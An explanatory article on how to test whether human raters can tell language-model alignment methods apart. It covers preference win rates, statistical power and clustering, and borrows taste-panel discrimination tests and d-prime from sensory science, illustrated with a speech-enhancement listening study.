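# Can Human Raters Tell Alignment Methods Apart?

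## Alignment methods, preference ratings and chance

In human preference evaluation, people compare AI language models by reading two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Developers use it to judge alignment interventions, which are changes to a model's training or instructions meant to make it behave as intended. Helpfulness and tone can't be checked against an answer key, so a person's choice is often the nearest thing to a measurement. Each choice is called a preference rating, and a model's win rate is the share of choices that go to it.

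Suppose a laboratory trains two versions of a model by different methods and shows their answers to raters, who cast 52 votes for the new version and 48 for the old. The new method may be slightly better, the two may be equally good, or 100 votes may be too few to tell. To choose among these explanations, we need to know how the models' training differed, how the raters voted, and how likely a split like this is to occur by chance.

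### Four training methods

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. They then train it further to give people useful answers, and four methods for this further training appear often in comparisons.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers that annotators or other models have written for a set of prompts. No separate model scores the answers at this stage (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

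In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Much early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual safeguard against over-optimizing for the reward, a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point.

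Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no new answers generated during training. It widens the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

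RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model supplying the preference labels. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, count Constitutional AI as a special case of RLAIF in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. RLAIF is attractive partly because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent.

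According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, often with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) models went through SFT and then an "online" form of DPO, in which the model writes new pairs of responses during training and a reward model ranks them. So a comparison of PPO and DPO may well involve two models with the same pre-training and SFT, whose training differs only near the end. Lambert also holds that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the initial model and the data. Comparisons of such similar models may therefore find only small differences.

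### How people compare two answers

In a typical pairwise rating, the rater sees a prompt with two answers labelled A and B, and does not know which model wrote which. For example, in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three annotators compared 150 anonymised pairs in random order and could answer A, B or tie. *DARC* (2026) randomises the left-right order separately for each rater and comparison, and shuffles the prompts so that raters do not all reach the same ones last, when they are tired. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) looked for a bias toward the first or second answer and found none, so raters may not favour either side. But randomising the order takes almost no effort and removes the need to rely on that result.

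Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see that it is longer or has more bullet points than another. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate emoji summaries of Bangla sentences by eight models. The average number of emojis a model produced accounted for 79 per cent of the variation between the models' scores. Emoji summaries are an unusual case, but Sadab and Sakhawat relate this result to a well-documented tendency to prefer longer outputs.

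A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" allows ties because it has a neutral middle. A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point scale used in some early RLHF work, forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce ratings from either kind of scale to a winner before training on them. A decisive judgment is one that names a winner. Lee (2026) counts only decisive judgments in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reasoning that ties carry no information about direction. The preference margin is the distance between the win rate among these judgments and 50 per cent, so a win rate of 58 per cent is a margin of 0.08.

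Dropping ties is convenient, but it overstates how much the difference between two answers matters to people in general. If a fifth of raters have no preference, the win rate is calculated from only the other four-fifths. Dropping ties also shrinks the sample, since 1,000 ratings with 20 per cent ties leave 800 decisive ones.

### What a win rate mixes together

A win rate combines whether the models differ, whether people notice the difference, and whether those who notice agree on which model is better. Software can often show that two models differ by comparing their outputs directly. A discrimination test measures whether people notice a difference by asking them to tell two things apart, regardless of which they prefer. A preference rating reflects both noticing and preference in a single number.

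A simple model makes the blurring exact. Suppose some raters notice a difference and vote by taste, while the others notice nothing and guess evenly. Then

margin = (share who notice) × (share of noticers who prefer the new model − ½)

A win rate of 52 per cent, or a margin of 0.02, is equally consistent with 4 per cent of raters noticing the change and all liking it, and with everyone noticing it and 52 per cent liking it while 48 per cent dislike it. A developer would want to treat these cases very differently, because the change is a nearly invisible improvement in the first but displeases almost half the people who encounter it in the second.

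*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a real split of this size, though between two ways of using a model rather than two training methods. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. When the model was given ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the answer without it 41.9 per cent of the time, and rated the rest about the same. Excluding ties, the split is 48 to 52.

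Yet the researchers had used an AI evaluator to select pairs of answers with substantial differences, and four in five ratings named a winner. The 52 to 48 total also combines opposite preferences, so it does not show that memory makes no difference. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both answers, participants preferred the one without memory by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. They preferred the one with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and by 44.1 to 34.9 for GPT-5.2. The study kept only 821 ratings across three sets of instructions and three models, so chance could account for the smaller gaps, but it is a less likely explanation for the Gemini gap.

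### Chance, with a coin

If nobody could tell the models apart, every vote would be a coin toss, and 100 votes would split 52 to 48 or more unevenly about 76 per cent of the time. The laboratory's result is therefore what one would expect if there were no difference.

A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. By convention, researchers accept a risk of at most 5 per cent, called the significance level. With 100 tosses, this means calling the coin biased only if one side comes up at least 61 times, which happens with a fair coin about 3.5 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to 60 would raise the risk to 5.7 per cent, just over the limit.

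A rule that strict will also miss real differences. Power is the probability that a study finds a difference of a stated size if it exists. The 61-toss rule has 98 per cent power to detect a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Power falls to 46 per cent for a 60 per cent coin and to about 5 per cent for a 52 per cent coin, barely above the rate of false alarms.

The rare successes with that last coin are also misleading. Each requires at least 61 heads or 61 tails, so the measured margin is at least 0.11 when the true margin is 0.02. About one in eight also points the wrong way, toward tails. When a small study detects a difference that is really small, it therefore nearly always overestimates its size.

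A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which win rates are compatible with the data, not just whether an even split is. The method produces an interval containing the true win rate in 95 per cent of studies. For 52 votes out of 100, the interval runs from about 42 to 62 per cent. For 520 out of 1,000 it runs from 49 to 55, and for 5,200 out of 10,000 from 51 to 53. All three studies have the same win rate, but only the largest rules out an even split.

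Failing to find a difference with 100 votes is also weak evidence that two models are equal. The interval includes both 50 per cent and 60 per cent, and most developers would consider 60 per cent a large win. Lee argues that inconclusive human evaluations often reflect too few judgments rather than equality between models. Showing that a difference is too small to matter requires a different procedure, equivalence testing, in which the largest difference that counts as negligible is fixed in advance.

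### How many judgments a margin needs

The number of judgments needed follows from two requirements. If there is no difference, the observed win rate scatters around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of decisive judgments. For significance at the 5 per cent level, the observed margin must exceed 1.96 of those standard deviations. If there is a true margin, the observed one scatters around it by about the same amount. For the observed margin to clear the bar 90 per cent of the time, the true margin must sit a further 1.28 standard deviations above the bar. The true margin therefore has to equal (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives the rule that Lee uses:

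n = (z for significance + z for power)² ÷ (4 × margin²)

Here "z" is the number of standard deviations corresponding to each requirement. At 5 per cent significance and 90 per cent power, the rule is about 2.63 divided by the squared margin. Reducing the power to 80 per cent lowers the constant to 1.96.

| True win rate | Margin | Decisive judgments, 90% power | Decisive judgments, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
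| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 49 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,050 | 785 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,600 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 | 19,600 |

Halving a win rate's margin over 50 per cent quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. Detecting a 55 per cent win rate therefore takes about 800 more judgments than detecting a 60 per cent one, and detecting 51 per cent takes nearly 20,000 more than detecting 52 per cent.

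*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, independently calculated that detecting a 65 per cent win rate requires about 114 observations, close to the 117 given by the rule. Part of the difference arises because the rule assumes that votes vary as much at 65 per cent as at 50, which slightly overstates the number needed when the result is lopsided.

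The same rule gives the smallest margin that a finished study could reliably have detected, about 1.62/√n for n decisive judgments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this the minimum detectable effect. A study with 100 decisive judgments can reliably detect a win rate of 66 per cent, one with 400 can detect 58 per cent, and one with 1,000 can detect 55 per cent. If the check on 150 answer pairs described earlier yields one decisive majority verdict per pair, it can reliably detect only win rates of about 63 per cent or more.

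### When judgments repeat one another

Votes on the same pair of answers are not independent, although all of this assumes that every judgment is, like a coin toss. How often raters agree indicates how far their votes depart from independence.

Human raters often disagree about which response is better. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, two raters picked the same winner 57.6 per cent of the time on average, when chance agreement would be about 50 per cent. Researchers usually correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of raters in AttuneBench had kappas of −0.02, 0.21 and 0.23. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that even screened experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time when two of them judged the same item in MultiPref, a large public dataset. MultiPref used a five-point scale,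 so some of that disagreement may be about how much better an answer was rather than which was better.

*SocialArena* (2026) reports that all three of its raters agreed on 39 per cent of items, against 6 per cent for random guessing. The 6 per cent figure assumes that guessers choose evenly among four labels. If they mostly used two, all three would agree by chance about a quarter of the time, and the 39 per cent would be less impressive.

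People do not always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". Seventy-five repeats from ten people give only a rough estimate, but a person's slight preferences seem to repeat at close to the rate expected by chance.

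Raters can have low agreement even when they read carefully. If every rater chooses the new model with a probability of 52 per cent on every prompt, two of them will agree only 50.1 per cent of the time. When agreement is high, a second rating of the same pair of responses partly repeats the first, so it adds less information about the training method than a rating of a different pair. If the new model makes an obvious mistake on one prompt, for example, ten raters will all vote against it, but their votes are strong evidence only about that prompt and weak evidence about the training method.

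The design effect measures the loss. It is the factor by which a sample must grow because judgments in the same cluster resemble each other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and gives the standard approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

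Here m is the number of judgments per cluster. For two-way choices by raters with the same overall leanings, the correlation between votes on one pair equals kappa. With three votes per pair and a kappa of 0.2, which is near the upper values in AttuneBench, the design effect is 1.4, so 300 votes carry as much information as 214 independent ones. The number of judgments needed for a 52 per cent win rate rises from 6,600 to about 9,200.

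Adding more raters to the same prompts soon stops helping. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of them is worth only five independent judgments. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 people each judge the same 400 pairs, for a total of 40,000 assignments. If the correlation within a pair were 0.1, these would be worth fewer than 3,700 independent judgments. The study sensibly reports a majority verdict for each pair. This leaves about 134 verdicts in each of its three comparisons, enough to detect a majority win rate of about 64 per cent. Repeated ratings by an AI model can add very little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model on one benchmark were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

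Votes cluster by rater as well as by prompt. One rater may consistently favour long answers while another dislikes them, so each rater's votes tend to be correlated. If each rater judges 100 different pairs, even a correlation of 0.01 among one person's votes gives a design effect of 1.99, which means the study needs about twice as many votes.

In Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study, three raters scored eight models on 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis, which treats the sentences as the sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. An analysis that treats the raters as the sample found none. With three raters, the second analysis has very little power, so its result doesn't show that the models are equal, but it does mean that the 19 differences may be specific to these three people. Dropping one rater changed which model came first in two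 of three cases. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters on the same 290 sentences; with three raters, no number of sentences would be enough.

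## How taste panels test for a noticeable difference

More votes make a win rate more precise, but they won't reveal a difference if people's preferences about it cancel out. Food companies faced this problem long before AI developers did. A company that switches to a cheaper sweetener needs to know whether customers will notice and whether they will mind. Sensory science, the study of how people perceive products, uses a different kind of test for each question.

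Suppose 100 tasters can all tell an old drink from a new one, but 50 prefer the old and 50 the new. A preference test would show an even split, as it might if the drinks were identical. If the same people instead try to pick the odd sample out of three, all 100 succeed. Guessing would produce about 33 successes, and 42 would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level. A company that ran only the preference test could wrongly conclude that nobody would notice the change, even though half the tasters preferred the old drink.

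In *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, Lawless (2013) calls matching the test to its objective the central dogma of the field. A company should therefore not use a preference test to find out whether people notice a change. Lawless also warns that an average liking score can mislead when some consumers strongly like a product and others strongly dislike it.

Discrimination and preference tests also need different statistics. In a discrimination test, the tester knows the right answer, so only a score above chance is evidence of a difference, and the significance test is one-sided. In a preference test, there is no right answer and tasters may favor either product, so the significance test is two-sided.

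### Triangle, tetrad and forced choice

In a triangle test, each taster receives three samples under random code numbers, two of one product and one of the other, and picks the odd one out. A taster who guesses has a one in three chance of being right. Half the tasters receive two samples of the old product and half receive two of the new, and the order of the samples varies.

The tetrad test uses four samples, two of each product, and the taster sorts them into two matching pairs. Four samples can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so a guess again succeeds one time in three.

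In two-alternative forced choice, the taster receives one sample of each product and decides which has more of a named attribute, such as sweetness. A taster who guesses will be right 50 per cent of the time. The three-alternative version uses the same samples as a triangle test, but the taster looks for the sweetest or strongest sample instead of the odd one out. Both methods work only if the tester knows which attribute has changed and the tasters can recognise it. The triangle and tetrad tests can detect a change that nobody predicted.

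Tasters who are unsure must guess in all of these tests. Some people report a difference on the slightest suspicion while others wait until they are certain, and requiring a guess keeps this difference in caution from affecting the score. It does affect the score when people answer "same" or "different", so the tester has to include identical pairs to find out how often people answer "different" when the samples are the same.

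A forced-choice test looks much like the pairwise ratings that AI developers collect, since people choose one of two items in both. But there may be no correct choice when raters pick the better answer, as there is when they pick the longer one.

A simple way to interpret a score is to assume that some tasters always notice the difference and the rest always guess. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the relation:

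proportion correct = chance + (share who notice) × (1 − chance)

If 60 out of 100 people pass a triangle test, the formula implies that 40 noticed the difference and a third of the other 60 guessed correctly. The earlier margin formula for win rates uses the same split between noticers and guessers. Christensen considers this split almost always unrealistic, because the same person may notice a faint difference in one sip and miss it in the next.

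### Thurstone's model and d-prime

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone modeled this inconsistency by proposing that the same sample produces a slightly different impression each time a person tries it. A drink may seem a little sweeter on one occasion than on the next. In his model, these impressions follow a bell curve around an average, and a person compares two drinks by comparing one impression of each.

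D-prime is the distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. When d-prime is 0, the curves coincide and people can only guess. When it is 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart and the curves still overlap a lot.

The score in a two-alternative test follows directly. Let the old drink's impressions have an average of 0 and the new drink's an average of d-prime, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between one impression of each then has an average of d-prime and a standard deviation of √2. The taster is right whenever that difference is positive, so

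proportion correct = Φ(d-prime ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At a d-prime of 1, tasters are right 76 per cent of the time.

The triangle test needs a longer formula, because the taster has to compare distances. The taster is right when the two matching samples seem closer to each other than either does to the odd one. Christensen gives the probability as

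proportion correct = 2 ∫ [Φ(−z√3 + d-prime × √(2/3)) + Φ(−z√3 − d-prime × √(2/3))] φ(z) dz

with z running from 0 to infinity and φ standing for the height of the normal curve. At a d-prime of 1, this comes to only 42 per cent, less than 9 points above chance.

These scores determine how many judgments a test needs. If p₀ is the chance rate and p₁ the expected score, then for 5 per cent one-sided significance and 80 per cent power

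n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

| Test | Chance | Correct at d-prime 1 | Implied share who notice | Judgments at d-prime 1 | Judgments at d-prime 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-alternative | 33% | 63% | 45% | 16 | 65 |
| Two-alternative | 50% | 76% | 52% | 21 | 79 |
| Tetrad | 33% | 49% | 24% | 56 | 711 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 13% | 198 | 2,740 |

The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation raises the two-alternative figure from 21 to 23, but the ranking of the tests stays the same.

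With the same tasters and the same drinks, the implied share of people who notice a difference ranges from 13 to 52 per cent, depending on the test. A report that "13 per cent of people can tell the difference" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test. In theory, d-prime doesn't depend on the test, so researchers can use it to compare results from different methods.

The triangle and tetrad tests need especially large numbers of judgments to detect small differences. In the two-alternative test, a small d-prime raises the score above chance by about 0.28 × d-prime, so halving d-prime halves the rise and roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. In the triangle test, the rise is about 0.09 × d-prime², so halving d-prime cuts the rise to about a quarter and increases the number of judgments needed about fourteenfold.

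The two-alternative formula can also convert a win rate into d-prime, if raters all want the same thing and choose the answer that seems to have more of it. A 60 per cent win rate then corresponds to a d-prime of 0.36. To detect a difference of that size with 80 per cent power, a preference test needs 196 decisive judgments and a triangle test needs about 10,000, so a discrimination test is not always more sensitive. The triangle test is useful when people disagree about what is better or when nobody knows what has changed, but it is very inefficient for confirming a small improvement that everyone likes.

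### The odd sample and the strongest sample

The gap between 16 and 198 judgments is surprising, because the three-alternative and triangle tests can use the same samples. Tasters who fail to find the odd sample can still do well at naming the strongest, which the statistician N. T. Gridgeman called the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators.

Thurstone's model explains why tasters can do better when asked for the sweetest sample than when asked for the odd one out. Suppose two samples of the old drink strike a taster as 3 and 5 on some scale of sweetness, and the new drink as 6. Asked for the sweetest, the taster correctly chooses the new drink. If the question is which sample is the odd one out, the same taster wrongly chooses the one that seemed like a 3, because 5 and 6 are closer together. The impressions are the same in both cases, but a choice based on the distances between them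 discards some of the information they contain.

The paradox can be explained without the hint about what to look for, though a hint may well help when products differ in several ways. In the example, the drinks differ only in sweetness, and a taster who knew that in advance could still pick the wrong sample as the odd one.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested the explanation with 18 employees of a Dutch poultry research institute. They smelled sets of three paper strips dipped in different concentrations of a single scent. On separate occasions they looked for the odd strip, the strongest and the weakest. When the concentrations differed most, with one about a third of the other, the two groups of nine people found the odd strip 54 and 57 per cent of the time. They correctly identified the strongest strip 80 per cent of the time and the weakest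 91 per cent.

Converted to d-prime, the odd-strip scores become 1.66 and 1.84, and the other two become 1.63 and 2.28. Most of the paradox disappears, although the last figure is still higher than the rest. Each score came from only 54 judgments, so some scatter is expected. Frijters then fitted lines relating d-prime to concentration across all six comparisons. The average slope was 3.90 for the odd-strip task and 3.56 for the others, and the difference was not significant. The standard errors are large enough that the true slopes could still differ by about a quarter. The experiment supports d-prime as a common scale, but it doesn't show that conversions between tests are exact.

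The way people choose also matters for preference tests. Some researchers had concluded from an earlier experiment that people's preferences are more sensitive than their ability to spot an odd sample. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice* describes a repeat of that experiment with extra conditions. When the preference task required the same kind of decision as the odd-one-out task, people did no better at it. The earlier advantage therefore came from letting people choose the sample with the most of some quality, not from any special sensitivity of preference.

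### Preferences between identical samples

People also state preferences between identical products. In 1980 Ennis and Collins mailed two cigarettes from the same production run to each of 1,787 consumers and asked which they liked better. About 40 per cent preferred the first, 40 per cent the second, and only 20 per cent had no preference. The figures were very similar for all four brands in the study.

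Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran similar tests on more than 2,000 consumers. When the researchers gave people identical potato chips and a single "no preference" option, about 30 per cent chose that option, wherever it appeared on the response sheet. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did. When they offered two or three versions of "no preference", as many as 60 per cent chose one of them.

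This last result suggests that the form of the question produces many of the preferences. People who agree to a taste test and then see two options for having a preference and one for having none may assume that the products differ. Researchers call such hints demand characteristics. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options for chips*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) got slightly fewer false preferences by asking people to rate separately how much they liked each product, but most consumers still reported a preference between identical products.

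If people choose at random between identical samples, their votes split about evenly, and a forced-choice test produces a false winner no more often than its significance level allows. But many decisive votes are only weak evidence that people noticed a difference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters picked a winner four times out of five, the same proportion as for the identical cigarettes. They may still have seen a difference, since chatbot answers and cigarettes are very different things to judge, but the share of decisive ratings is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same raters and the same question.

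The order in which people try samples can affect which one they choose, even when the samples are identical. When Frijters gave people three identical strips and asked which smelled strongest, they chose the first 43 per cent of the time and the last 20 per cent, because the nose adapts to a smell. Readers don't adapt to text in the same way, but they may forget the first answer by the time they finish the last, so the order of the answers should vary too.

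Removing people who state false preferences often leaves only 20 to 35 per cent of the sample, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*. The researchers kept 80 to 90 per cent by using unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the usual hints.

A less wasteful method keeps everyone and compares the two sets of answers. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues present statistical tests for comparing real pairs with these "placebo" pairs in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. The comparison can reveal opposed preferences that cancel out in the win rate. Suppose 200 people compare two different drinks, and 90 prefer the first, 90 prefer the second and 20 have no preference. Another 200 people compare identical samples, and they split 70, 70 and 60. The win rate is 50 per cent in both groups, but according to a standard chi-squared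 test, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two sets of answers only about four times in a million. The most natural explanation is that people noticed a difference between the drinks and disagreed about which was better.

The equivalent for language models is a same-model pair, two answers from one model shown as if they came from two models. The answers differ, so a rater may have a good reason to prefer one. The baseline therefore measures variation within the model as well as raters' tendency to invent preferences. It is still the right comparison for judging a new training method, because both will also be present when raters compare the old model with the new one.

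### Who tastes, and how often

The size and makeup of the panel also depend on the question. Lawless describes discrimination panels of about 40 to 80 people, often company employees whose sense of taste the testers have checked. The larger panels are for similarity testing, which aims to show that a difference is too small to matter. Panels that describe products in detail have 8 to 12 people who have trained together on a shared vocabulary. Preference tests typically use at least 100 ordinary consumers of the product, and 300 or more if the company wants to advertise the result.

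Experienced tasters notice differences that most consumers miss, so if a trained panel can't tell two products apart under controlled conditions, the public probably can't either. Lawless considers this reasoning good but not conclusive, since any test can miss a real difference. The reverse inference is weaker, because customers may not notice or care about a difference that a trained panel can detect.

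Food companies don't ask a trained panel which product it likes, because the panel's job is to detect differences and training may have changed its members' tastes. AI developers sometimes use the same people for both tasks, training annotators on long guidelines and then treating their preferences as those of users. These annotators may be good at detecting whether a model has changed, but their preferences reflect how well its answers fit the guidelines, which may not be what users want.

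Testers can get more judgments from the same panel by repeating the test. Fifty tasters who each take four triangle tests produce 200 judgments, which is about the number needed at a d-prime of 1. But some people are better at tasting differences than others, so one person's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6 and the 200 judgments are equivalent to only 125 independent ones. *The power of sensory discrimination methods used in replicated difference and preference tests* (Bi and Ennis, 1999) calculates power for such tests with the beta-binomial model, which gives each taster a different probability of being right.

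Having each person repeat a test carries less risk of a false positive in discrimination tests than in preference tests. If two drinks are identical, even the best taster can only guess, with a one-third chance of success on every trial. The ordinary significance test therefore remains valid however many trials each person does, although its power will be lower than the number of judgments suggests. In a preference test, a 50 per cent average may combine people who always choose one drink with people who always choose the other. Each person's repeated votes are then correlated even though the population as a whole has no preference, and a small panel that happens to include a few more of one group can produce a significant result.

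### From drinks to text

In a triangle test of two language models, the rater sees a prompt and three answers, two from one model and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. The two matching answers must come from separate runs of the model on the same prompt. If they were identical, the rater could find the odd one by comparing the first few words, without noticing anything about how the models behave. The tester also needs settings that let the model's answers vary, because some settings make a model give almost the same answer every time.

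This makes the task harder in an important way. Two sips from one bottle are nearly the same liquid, so most of the noise in a taste test comes from the taster. Two answers from one model may recommend different restaurants, or one may be twice as long as the other. Rereading an answer reduces the noise in perceiving it, but doesn't reduce these differences. In the model's terms, the standard deviation beneath d-prime now includes both kinds of variation:

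d-prime = average difference between the models ÷ √(variance in perception + variance within a model)

If the two variances are equal, variation within a model lowers a d-prime of 1 to 0.71. The triangle test then needs about 720 judgments instead of 198, and a two-alternative test needs about 40 instead of 21.

Frijters noted that tasters often find all three samples in a triangle test different, even when two are physically identical, and suggested asking which two are most similar. This question suits text even better, because all three answers really are different. Raters also need some idea of what kind of similarity matters. If two of the three answers recommend Italian restaurants, a rater may pair them for that reason, even though the alignment intervention changed only the model's tone.

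A two-alternative test avoids this problem by naming the attribute. Developers often know what an intervention should change, so they can ask raters which answer flatters the user more or which gives more warnings. If the effect is large enough, a few dozen judgments may suffice. But the intervention may also have changed something nobody thought to ask about, so a developer worried about side effects will still need a more general test and many more judgments.

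As with preference ratings, many judgments of the same answers are not independent, and in a triangle test they can suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two models behave identically, but one of the three answers is unusually long by chance. Fifty raters might all choose it as the odd one. If it happened to be the one answer from the second model, the tester would count 50 correct judgments, and the difference between the models would appear overwhelming. The tester can avoid this problem by generating new answers for each trial or by treating all judgments of one set as a cluster.

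Using d-prime on text requires more caution. ASTM (2020), the standards organisation, says its method for converting results between tests applies only to products that differ on a single attribute and vary equally. Language models may well fail both conditions, because their answers can differ in length, tone and content at once, and one model may be much more consistent than the other.

Unequal variation can also distort a win rate. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers from 1927, considers two specimens that are equally good on average, but people perceive one less consistently than the other. Suppose models B and C are both two units better than model A on average. If the quality of A's and B's answers has a standard deviation of 1, B beats A 92 per cent of the time. If C's has a standard deviation of 2.5, C beats A only 77 per cent of the time. A higher win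 rate may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than better ones on average.

Food scientists devised the degree-of-difference test for products that vary from one sample to the next, so it could also suit text. The rater compares two samples and rates how different they are, for instance from "no difference" to "extremely different". Some pairs contain one sample of each product, and others two samples of the same product. If the average rating is higher for the mixed pairs, people perceive a difference between the products beyond the ordinary variation within each.

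With language models, the baseline should include same-model pairs from both models. Suppose one model always writes 200 words, while the other writes 100 or 300 words with equal probability. Mixed pairs always differ by 100 words. Pairs from the first model don't differ in length, and pairs from the second differ by 100 words on average. A tester who used only the first model as a baseline would find a difference and might mistake it for a change in average length, while a tester who used only the second would find none. Using both baselines shows that the second model's answers vary more in length.

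The degree-of-difference test also requires less reading than the tetrad. Ennis and Christensen (2014), in *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, calculated that the tetrad is more powerful for differences of the size that usually interest consumer researchers, but that this advantage could disappear if its two extra samples made people's impressions much noisier. At a d-prime of 1, the tetrad needs fewer judgments than the triangle test unless its fourth sample reduces d-prime to about 0.7. Garcia and Ennis (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, found that the fourth sample did reduce the measured difference, but not by enough to cancel the tetrad's advantage.

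Those children did not have to read long answers, though. If each answer is 300 words, a rater doing a tetrad test must read 1,200 words and remember the first answer well enough to compare it with the last. A degree-of-difference pair is only 600 words, and the rater can place both answers side by side. It may therefore be the better choice for long answers, even though the tetrad is better in theory.

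## Discrimination tests run on AI speech and text

Developers of speech-enhancement systems, which remove background noise from recordings, have much the same problem as developers comparing alignment methods. The best systems now get similar scores, and it is unclear whether anyone can hear the difference between them. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, gave the same listeners both a triangle test and a preference test on four of these systems.

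### Four systems that remove noise

The four systems, MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, were trained on the same data but work in different ways. Jepsen and Jensen ran them on 45 four-second recordings and set the results to equal loudness so that listeners could not tell them apart by volume alone. They added the original clean speech as a fifth source, which made ten pairs. After a headphone check, 92 volunteers each did 30 triangle trials and 30 preference trials online.

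Listeners found the odd recording in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, when guessing would have produced about 847 successes. The formulas from taste testing convert the scores as follows:

| Comparison | Correct | Implied share who notice | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 70% | 55% | 2.5 |
| Hardest pair: MambAttention and MeanFlowSE | 56% | 34% | 1.8 |
| Easiest pair: StoRM and clean speech | 83% | 75% | 3.4 |

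A d-prime of 2.5 is large. If the recordings differed in one attribute and listeners knew what to listen for, they would be right 96 per cent of the time in a two-alternative test. The 55 per cent figure understates the difference because finding the odd one out is hard.

The conversion also assumes that impressions vary along a single scale, but processed speech can be muffled, metallic and noisy at once. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Thurstone's model for several dimensions. The listener still picks the sample outside the closest pair, but noise in every dimension affects the perceived distances, so a score of 70 per cent implies a separation larger than 2.5. Such models used to be slow to fit, but Greengard and colleagues fitted one for colour vision in 0.3 seconds, compared with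 44 minutes for the usual simulation method. The multidimensional model would probably suit answers from language models too.

With about 250 triangle trials per pair, the experiment had 80 per cent power to detect a d-prime of about 0.9, half the d-prime of the hardest pair. It had much less power for any particular recording, because the 45 recordings and their pairings made 135 combinations with about 19 judgments each. If listeners could pick the odd sample in one of these combinations 56 per cent of the time, 19 judgments would show a significant difference only about half the time.

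Scores varied even more between recordings than between pairs of systems. The average score across the pairs tested was 34 per cent for one recording, no better than guessing, and 100 per cent for another. Each recording had about 56 judgments, so if all were equally easy, nearly every score would fall between 55 and 85 per cent, and chance therefore can't explain the whole range. Two language models might likewise answer a factual question in nearly the same way but a request for advice very differently. A single average would then depend on the mix of prompts.

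This variation also makes the ranking of the pairs uncertain. Jepsen and Jensen used each recording for only three of the ten pairs, so a pair may have scored well because it happened to get easy recordings. They also had no control over their volunteers' headphones, background noise or attention. Poor listening conditions usually hide differences, so they cast little doubt on the finding that people heard differences, but they make the exact d-prime less reliable.

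Automatic speech-quality scores were often poor predictors of what people could hear. PESQ, a widely used measure, had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' success in the triangle test. The best of the 20 measures reached 0.62.

### Noticing without preferring

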